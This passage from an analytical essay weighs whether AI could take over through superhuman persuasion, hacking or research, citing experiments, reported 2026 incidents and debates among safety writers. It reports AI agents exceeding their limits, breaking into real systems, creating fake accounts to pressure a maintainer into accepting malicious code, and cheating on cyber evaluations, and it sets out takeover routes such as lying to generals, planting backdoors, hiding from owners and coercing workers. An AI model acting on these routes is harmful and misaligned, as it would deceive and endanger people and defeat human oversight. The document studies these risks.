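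The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children after a conversation with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. In the June version, the AI raised 17.2 pence more per person than the control conversation and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, a nearly threefold difference. In the revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence.

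The sums were small, and participants had only just received them. In an earlier Forethought article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…* (2026), Linch objects that the donation claim is substantially overstated, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. It is even weaker evidence about whether someone would betray an employer or a country.

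The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, about four to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effects had faded too, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting supporters would have to keep talking to them, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Fading matters less if the AI needs one irreversible act, such as an engineer copying a file to an outside server, because the engineer only has to stay convinced until the copying finishes.

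### Elections, manipulation and the effect of knowing it's an AI

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. Simon reports that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, mainly through relevant facts and evidence. The effects were larger on a less partisan question, a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the AI argued in favour.

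Some of Hackenburg's team had also studied what makes an AI persuasive, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to pack in information both made the models much more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual did little. Simon notes that people have feared the opposite since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. The weak effect of tailoring also counts against one picture of superhuman persuasion, in which the AI finds the argument that a particular person can't resist. But the conversations were short, and an AI that had read someone's email for a year would know much more about them.

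The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. A case closer to a takeover occurred in the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026, when a model in a cybersecurity exercise went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Deceiving the maintainer was one way for the model to gain access to software. Human criminals do this too, so the case is evidence that an AI may attempt such deception unprompted, but weaker evidence about whether it would do so better than a person.

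An AI attempting a takeover would probably deceive people, so tests of honest argument could understate the danger. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards participants could commit to an action and put money towards it.

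The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the size of the effect varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting those tactics. The results also do not support the idea that an AI becomes irresistible once it is allowed to manipulate people, although ethical rules kept the researchers from trying anything that could do serious harm.

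Warning people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

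Suspicion about an AI's motives, however, can make it less persuasive. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who thought it politically biased. An official who knows that her adviser is an AI may be less guarded than she would be with a human, until she learns that the AI is pursuing a goal of its own.

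### Why so little of this shows up outside experiments

Tadepalli looked for evidence after the American midterm elections of November 2026 that political campaigns and intelligence agencies were getting results from AI persuasion and found almost none, though we would expect some if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily, and the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of those it targeted. Between 10 and 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

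Tadepalli attributes the gap to how the experiments work. Participants have signed up, researchers pay them for their attention, and the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who will read them. A canvasser at the door has to get the person's attention first. Simon also argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it wouldn't be enough for an AI to take over a country.

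Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the midterm money bought advertisements, and in the experiments, one-way messages persuaded people much less than conversations did. Polls miss for many reasons, so a late swing to the Democrats doesn't show that Republican advertising had no effect. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations using ChatGPT in OpenAI's first report reached a real audience, but that report dates from 2024, when the models were much worse. The 1.7% reply rate is the strongest evidence because it measures whether people reply at all, which the experiments didn't test.

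In an experiment outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Linch reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. The model posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, since an AI attempting a takeover would lie too. However, the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention.

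Linch ranks persuasive ability in four tiers: the median person, the median professional at a given task, the best humans, and superhuman. The third tier includes Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. To reach the fourth, an AI must be meaningfully better than such people in several important respects, but it doesn't need anything like hypnosis. This standard falls between the weak sense and the strong one. By December, Linch placed current AI between professionals and the best humans in laboratory tests, but only between the median person and the median professional in the world at large. The second estimate covers long relationships and building movements as well as single conversations. Linch judges it partly from how little has visibly changed and partly from adoption rates. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other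 office work, whereas software engineers adopted it very quickly.

An AI has to get people's attention before it can persuade them, and this protects some people much better than others. A voter can ignore a text message, but a minister who asks an AI to summarise her papers every morning already gives it her attention, as does an engineer who works with one all day. The first premise is therefore weak for an AI that has escaped and has to contact strangers, and much stronger for one that people in power already use.

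### Whether humans are already near the limit

One argument against superhuman persuasion is that evolution has already optimised humans for persuasion, leaving little room for AI to surpass the best of them. For a very long time, people who were good at persuading others gained allies, status and mates. Being good at multiplying large numbers brought no such advantage, which would explain why machines beat humans at it.

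This is not very convincing as a claim about persuaders. Evolution also shaped human legs for running, but a bicycle is faster. Human persuasion evolved among people who spoke face to face to a few dozen others, and evolution could not give anyone the memory of a million conversations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that many strategies work only after a lot of refinement on similar targets, and that no human has the data or the time for this. An AI that learns from millions of conversations could have both. The finding that extra training made models considerably more persuasive supports this, as does the AI's lead over the debaters.

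The argument is stronger when applied to the people being persuaded. If evolution made humans good at persuading others, it should also have made them good at resisting persuasion, because anyone who could be talked into anything would have lost their food and friends. Some limits on persuasion would then come from the listener, and a more skilled speaker couldn't remove them.

The results of Hackenburg and colleagues hint at such a limit. The shift in attitudes rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims, so each tripling added about the same number of points. Going from about 12 claims to about 37 added about four points. If the pattern held, another four points would take well over a hundred claims in the same quarter of an hour, more than most people could read and think about. This suggests that adding facts to a short conversation soon brings little further gain.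 It doesn't rule out gains from methods the experiments didn't use, such as years of friendship or control over most of what a person reads.

### What a takeover would require of persuasion

Linch argues that many of the most likely ways for an AI to take over, especially the early ones, rely heavily on superhuman manipulation, and that people working on AI safety pay too little attention to it. After new reports in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch added a note to the article that superhuman persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, an AI may have other ways to gain power by the time it is that persuasive.

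Linch counts as persuasion anything that skilfully changes what people believe, want, notice or expect others to do. By that definition, almost any takeover plan that involves people needs some persuasion. Whether it needs *superhuman* persuasion depends mostly on how many specific people the AI has to win over.

Suppose a takeover needs the cooperation of twenty named people, such as the heads of the armed forces and the staff who control the AI's data centres. If the AI has an independent 95% chance of persuading each of them, its chance of persuading all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If its chance with each person is 70%, which would still be extremely high for requests to commit treason, its chance of persuading all twenty is less than one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and the real situation could be worse for the AI, since anyone who refuses may also raise the alarm. A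 plan like this therefore needs something close to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense.

An AI could improve these odds by working on the people around its target, as in the story of the politician and her oldest adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the essay that story comes from, adds that people have a poor record of sticking to the truth when everyone they trust believes something else. The approach could be very effective. But an AI that controls most of what a leader sees, and most of what her friends believe, already has a great deal of the power that persuasion was supposed to explain. A second AI might warn her, although according to the essay it probably wouldn't always be able to catch the lies.

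The second premise may also be stronger than necessary, because people don't always have to act against their interests. One of Linch's examples is convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup that was certain to win but stay out of one that might fail. An AI could recruit all ten by telling each that the other nine had agreed, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Human plotters can use the same trick, so it requires a believable lie more than a superhuman argument. It also fails as soon as two generals meet with no computer in the room and compare what they were told.

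Winning over the people at the top might not be enough either. A president who trusts an AI completely can order protection for its data centres, but officials, judges and soldiers still have to carry out the order, and many of them will never have spoken to the AI. The third premise holds best when one person's decision is hard to reverse, such as when an engineer lets a model copy itself out of a company's control. Even then, the AI has only avoided shutdown and still has to find resources and overcome opposition.

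Current AI is superhuman in the weak sense, at least in text conversations with strangers who have agreed to talk. No experiment has come close to demonstrating superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, and no ethics board would approve one that tried. An AI would need roughly that level of ability if its takeover depended on persuading specific people who were unwilling. It could succeed with much less persuasive ability if it could choose whom to approach and try someone else when refused.

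## Superhuman coding and hacking: what control of computers would and would not give

Hacking would let an AI bypass some of the people it would otherwise have to persuade. An engineer who refuses to give up a password can't stop an AI that can get into the server without one. How much this would help the AI depends on what it can do with a computer once it is inside.

Coding means writing software that works as intended. Hacking means getting into computers against their owners' wishes, which involves finding flaws in other people's software, moving between machines and often staying unnoticed. The skills overlap, because someone who understands a program well can see where it might break. But a programmer can rerun a faulty program as often as she likes, while a failed break-in may alert the owner. Neither skill gives full control of physical systems. An intruder in a waterworks' control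 computers can open and close every motorized valve, but can't clear a blocked pipe or turn a valve that only has a handwheel.

Coding skill can also give an AI access without any hacking. A company that uses an AI to write its software has already given it access to the code, and the AI could add a backdoor to use later. Superhuman hacking matters more to an AI that starts outside the systems it needs.

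### The hacking route

The argument for this route is that nearly everything important runs on software, including banks, telephone networks, power grids, weapons and the data centres that run AI, and software has flaws, so an attacker more skilled than any human organisation could take over much of it. The AI would then have money and computers for more copies of itself, and it could stay hidden by altering records and reading its investigators' email. It would also have leverage over governments, because it could interfere with their weapons and infrastructure. To complete a takeover, it would have to keep all this until people could no longer undo it.

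The first step is largely true, but some systems that run on software can't be controlled over a network. Until 2019, the system that carried American nuclear command messages used eight-inch floppy disks. Other systems are online but have a manual fallback. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and the power was back within hours. They could have sent the same crews after an attack by a better hacker, though that hacker might also have damaged equipment that takes months to replace.

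Isolation can fail too. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives that people carried in. An AI could do the same, but it would need somebody to carry the drive. Isolation also does little to keep an AI from the money and computing power it needs early on, because most of both are online.

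### How well AI can break in

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble real ones. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. It also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which covers the institute's May update, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulation called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs factories and power stations.

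OpenAI and Anthropic have both built stronger models since then, so these results are a lower bound on what AI could do by December. The scores could be too low for an AI with plenty of servers, because UK AISI found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power than standard tests allow. Some scores could also be too high, because the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

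Models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during security tests in which the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These break-ins are good evidence that current models can get past some real defences. They don't show that AI is superhuman at hacking in the strongest sense, because that would require comparing a model with a national intelligence service.

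The main objection to the claim that a superhuman attacker could take over much of the world's software is that defenders have AI too. They can look for flaws before an attacker does, and they have the advantage of owning the source code and being allowed to fix it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't last long. In July UK AISI found that two leading models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

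Defenders might be at a disadvantage against a superintelligent AI. Their best tool could even be another copy of the AI attacking them, and they would have to decide whether to trust it.

How much the defenders' AI helps also depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose the defenders' AI secures 99 of every 100 computers. If there are a hundred million servers, an attacking AI that can use any of them still has a million to choose from, but one that needs a particular weapons system has only a 1% chance of finding it unsecured. Good defence could therefore protect the most important targets and still leave an AI plenty of computers to run on.

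### The Medicare breach and the July test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website using code alone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got in without an account or a password.

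The agent didn't have to deceive anyone, because no human gatekeeper stood between it and the server. It retrieved only some unpublished data and read parts of the portal's program files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or kept a way back in. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes the portal's contents as aggregate data about health spending. The agent succeeded partly by giving up on a well-defended target and trying a weaker one, which works only when the attacker doesn't need the first target in particular.

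People mattered after the break-in, but they responded slowly. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, which an AI trying to hide the breach would not have done. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, nearly three months after the break-in. OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

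In UK AISI's own testing that July, a model tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer. The institute's *Incident Report* says that seven models were set a security challenge, which was run 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking.

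In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and submitted it to a public open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the code before it could reach the project's users. The model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure environment built for the purpose. UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

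Human attackers have gotten past maintainers by being patient. An attacker using a false name spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts complained that the volunteer was too slow. The attacker became a co-maintainer and added a backdoor in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. A maintainer's refusal in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people will keep stopping such attempts, particularly if an AI can try to win over thousands of maintainers at once.

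The institute's researchers later built 100 simulated versions of the situation to measure how often models would attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. These figures measure readiness to attack more than skill. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

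Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical barriers. In one run, it couldn't get an email account or get past a website's check for automated sign-ups. A hired person could have done both in a few minutes. A little human help would be more useful to an AI in that position than much better code.

### Keeping what it has taken

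Owners can disconnect a computer and rebuild it. In July, UK AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. A whole company can recover too. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya disabled computers across the shipping company Maersk. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff kept moving cargo with far less help from computers than usual.

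Maersk was also lucky. The program wiped every copy of a crucial database except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. A superintelligent attacker would presumably look for the backups first, and might hide in the tools that people use to rebuild. It could also attack thousands of organisations at once, and only a limited number of specialists could repair the damage. And owners can't respond to a break-in they don't know about, as the Medicare case shows. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that makes itself obvious, but much weaker against one that quietly takes a little from many places.

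Leverage is hard to keep secret, because a threat only works if the victim knows about it. An AI that controlled a country's power grid could threaten to turn it off unless the government left the AI's data centres alone. But if the data centres had no separate power supply, carrying out the threat could shut them down too, and the government might call the AI's bluff. Threatening one city would be more credible than threatening the whole country, but it would also give everyone else a reason to start disconnecting their systems.

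Computers that an AI has hacked still need people to maintain them, since software can't replace a failed disk or a leaking coolant pipe. This isn't a problem for the AI while the hack is secret, because the technicians keep working for the owner and unknowingly help the AI. Once the owner finds out, the technicians can unplug the machines. Hacking alone therefore gives an AI a strong position only while it stays hidden. After that, it needs guards or machines to stop the technicians from switching it off.

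### What hacking could supply alone

Of the things a takeover requires, avoiding shutdown is the one an AI could come closest to achieving by hacking alone. An AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be very hard to remove, because people would have to find every copy. But the largest models need racks of specialised chips that few organisations own, so the AI might have only a small fraction of the world's computers to hide on.

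Hacking could also supply a good part of the resources. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, so theft on this scale doesn't require superhuman skill. Bank transfers are easier to stop. When hackers tried to take nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, banks blocked most of the payments, and the hackers got away with about $81 million. But an AI would still have to buy physical resources such as land or a power station with the money it stole, and the people who sold them to it would become collaborators.

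For physical work, an AI could use only machines that are already connected, and most of those do one job. A robot arm in a car factory welds whatever people and conveyor belts put in front of it. RAND warns of a future with millions of hackable robots, which would change this.

Hacking could do great damage to people who resisted the AI, but it might not defeat them. An AI that read every order and cut off every headquarters would have an enormous advantage over an army, but soldiers without working radios could still take their rifles and walk to a data centre. To stop them, the AI would need its own forces or control of weapons that work without human crews. Hacking could cause mass casualties more easily than a takeover. A power failure that outlasted the fuel for hospital generators could kill many people, although causing one would require an attack that did far more lasting damage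 than the one in Ukraine.

Hacking contributes least to keeping infrastructure running. An AI could operate a power station's control software very well, but the station would still shut down when a turbine bearing wore out. To replace soldiers and repair crews as well as operators, the AI would need machines that nobody has built yet.

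## Superhuman research: new technology and the need for hands to build it

An AI that relies on persuasion needs people who will listen, and one that relies on hacking is limited to machines that already exist. An AI that could invent whatever it lacked might escape both limits. The argument for this research route has three premises:

1. The AI could design technology that decides a conflict with humanity.
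2. It could get that technology built.
3. It could do both before anyone reacts.

Yudkowsky (2006) argues that intelligence wins conflicts by inventing new means. Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and nothing about them hinted that they would one day drive tanks. They beat lions with weapons that lions couldn't counter, and a much more intelligent AI might do the same to humans. The comparison is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that they would come quickly. Humans needed thousands of generations of trial and error to develop their weapons, and they already had hands to build them with.

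The atomic bomb is a more recent example. Physicists understood the basic idea before the United States began its bomb project in earnest in 1942. The work still took about three years and, at its peak, some 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Over 90% of the money went to factories and materials. The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years. They helped it end World War II but didn't give it permanent control of other countries, which it didn't try to get. An AI might try, but to take over this way it would need either a larger advantage than the United States had or a greater willingness to use it.

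### The laboratory-by-order story

The best-known version of the research route is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, an AI with internet access designs molecules and orders them from commercial laboratories. It bribes or persuades somebody, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to combine them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds better machinery, until the AI has machines that copy themselves and need nothing from human industry. Everyone then dies at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it would presumably think of something better.

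The AI in this story is a better scientist than all of humanity, but it still needs laboratory staff to fill its order, a courier to deliver it, and a person to mix the materials. None of them is a willing collaborator in the sense used here, because none knows who the customer is. Recruiting them takes a believable email and some money, but no extraordinary skill. If the laboratories checked their orders and refused this one, or nobody would do the mixing, the AI would need a robot that could do the work.

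*AGI Ruin* lists other ways an AI could become too dangerous to correct. Its owners might authorise it to build such machines. The AI might also hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or be able to treat people as "manipulable machinery". So Yudkowsky doesn't think a catastrophe depends on research alone, although research is his usual example.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the book's website, explains that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, or could take control of robots. A superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

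With two assistants instead of 130,000 workers, the AI would need technology that could do the work of the miners, electricians and soldiers a less inventive AI would hire. An AI with more helpers could manage with much less remarkable inventions.

### Thinking in place of experiments

The laboratory scenario can happen quickly only if the AI gets a new technology right with very little trial and error. *Contra EY*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, questions whether it could.

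Yudkowsky argues that a much smarter mind could learn from far less evidence than humans need. The theoretical limit he mentions is that each new bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose an AI has narrowed a design down to a million equally likely candidates, and only one works. It needs at least 20 yes-or-no results to find the right one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Testing the candidates one at a time would take about half a million tests on average.

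Intelligence could therefore save a lot of laboratory work. But if each experiment takes a week, and the AI needs each result before it can plan the next, it still has to wait 20 weeks. Real experiments also seldom divide the possibilities so neatly. The AI would need fewer experiments if published research already ruled out most of the candidates, but nobody knows how often that would be true.

Yudkowsky can point to one success. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes into which proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system far from superintelligent, predicted many of them accurately. It shows that an AI can learn a lot from old experiments, but it relied on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. Predicting a protein's shape is also a much narrower problem than designing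 a microscopic factory.

AI has advanced very fast in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the result, which makes it hard to argue that AI can't have difficult new ideas. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a new machine may have a flaw that appears only when somebody builds it.

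### How good AI is at choosing experiments

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science, because its experiments run on computers but still take time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose these experiments. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the programs. The tasks were eight open-ended problems in AI development, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

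Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 23 hours to reach a given score, a model with that efficiency would need 10. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

If laboratory science worked the same way, an AI that was 2.3 times as efficient would cut a ten-year research programme to a little over four years. After another year of doubling every three months, it would be about 37 times as efficient, and the programme would take just over three months. The third premise would then look much more plausible.

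There are good reasons not to rely on that calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, which most laboratory work lacks. When they hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency. It has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

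None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the scientific literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. This doesn't show that AI can't invent, because the tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

In a further test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score wouldn't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is unusually direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experimenting, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. But these were short experiments on computers, and physical ones may be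 harder to predict.

Choosing better experiments doesn't necessarily make a whole laboratory faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the lab's own AI progress, as Decrypt explained in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

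Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may be doing much of the work just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after the lab had released four models in five weeks, and the head of a company has reasons to sound optimistic. His remark is weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured speed-up would be.

### From designs to machines

In a 2026 essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on. For each, Cotra asks what would happen if people stopped working on it. At "adequacy", AI could make at least some progress alone. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without humans.

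Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and thinks it may already have arrived. Parity might follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would come later, because it also requires enough robots and other machines in the right places. Until then, even an AI that was the best scientist in the world could still depend on a technician to replace a failed server.

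How long that would last depends partly on why today's robots are so limited. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, agree with Cotra that the main problem is software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* predicts hard limits even with perfect training simulations and the best possible learning algorithm. For example, robot hands are often surprisingly weak. An AI could presumably design better hands, but somebody would have to make them, find out how they break and try again.

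Robots also have to become numerous. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. If there were 10,000 useful humanoid robots and the number doubled every year, there would be 100 million after a little over 13 years and a billion after about 17. Lee, who thinks self-sufficient AI is probably decades away, allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to robots in those numbers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when there will be a robot good enough to mass-produce. In Forethought's scenario, though, the doubling would start from a larger base, because people working under AI direction would first increase physical output tenfold.

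The same essay puts nanotechnology, with machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks, at the end of this industrial growth, while the laboratory story puts something similar at the beginning. Forethought expects a delay because some kinds of research can't speed up without more physical infrastructure for experiments. Yudkowsky's AI avoids this delay because it needs hardly any experiments.

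Cotra also takes the faster path seriously. She describes superintelligent systems directing people and robots in a laboratory until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that engineers can build airliners but are nowhere close to building something that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI complains that almost nobody is estimating how long AI would need to develop particular technologies. Without such estimates, it is hard to justify confidence in either order.

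### Self-sufficiency and the timing of each grade

Until robots can mine, build and repair, an AI would destroy itself by destroying its human workforce. How much this delays a catastrophe depends on how severe the catastrophe is.

An AI could cause mass casualties before it became self-sufficient, because it could kill millions of people and still have billions left to run its power stations. But it would have a reason to be careful, because a disaster in the wrong place could stop chip production, and a panic could close the ports that chips are shipped through.

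Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks. They would then depend on those people, and would have to keep enough of them fed, housed and at least grudgingly cooperative.

An AI that wants to survive has to wait to kill everyone until it no longer needs people to keep it running. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track that number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The AI could then survive without the rest of humanity, but it would still need that group. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no reason to wait, but it would still need a means of killing everyone.

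Advanced nanotechnology would remove the wait, because the same invention would be both the weapon and the replacement workforce. This is why the laboratory story can go from a few hired helpers to extinction without a long takeover in between. If nanotechnology is slow or impossible to develop, the AI needs robots and probably years of human cooperation.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, assumes that neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence is possible. In its scenario, an AI takes power in one country through social manipulation and cooperation with humans, builds a large robot industry there, and uses it to help destroy everyone else. If this could work, even extinction wouldn't require superhuman research, because the AI could rely on robots much like the ones companies already hope to sell. But other governments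 could watch the factories go up for years, so the AI would need a good explanation for them or enough military strength to make interference dangerous.

### The charge that these stories can't be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables instead of clear premises and evidence. They argue that nobody can disprove a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none about earlier systems.

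They mainly dispute the claims that AI will have alien motives and that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which people can notice problems and fix them. An AI at such a stage might be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI develops this way, people will also have time to respond to its inventions, which counts against the third premise of the research route.

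The charge of untestability also applies to the research route. If a chemist shows that one proposed machine is impossible, a defender can always reply that a superintelligence would find another. That reply may be correct, but the defender could give it whatever the chemist discovered, so it can't count as evidence.

*AGI Ruin* answers part of this. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but says they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. The story therefore can't be fully tested, whether or not it is true. Critics in online debates reply that a change of circumstances doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That reply helps only if the differences between weak and powerful AI are as harmless as those between America and Australia, which is what the two sides disagree about.

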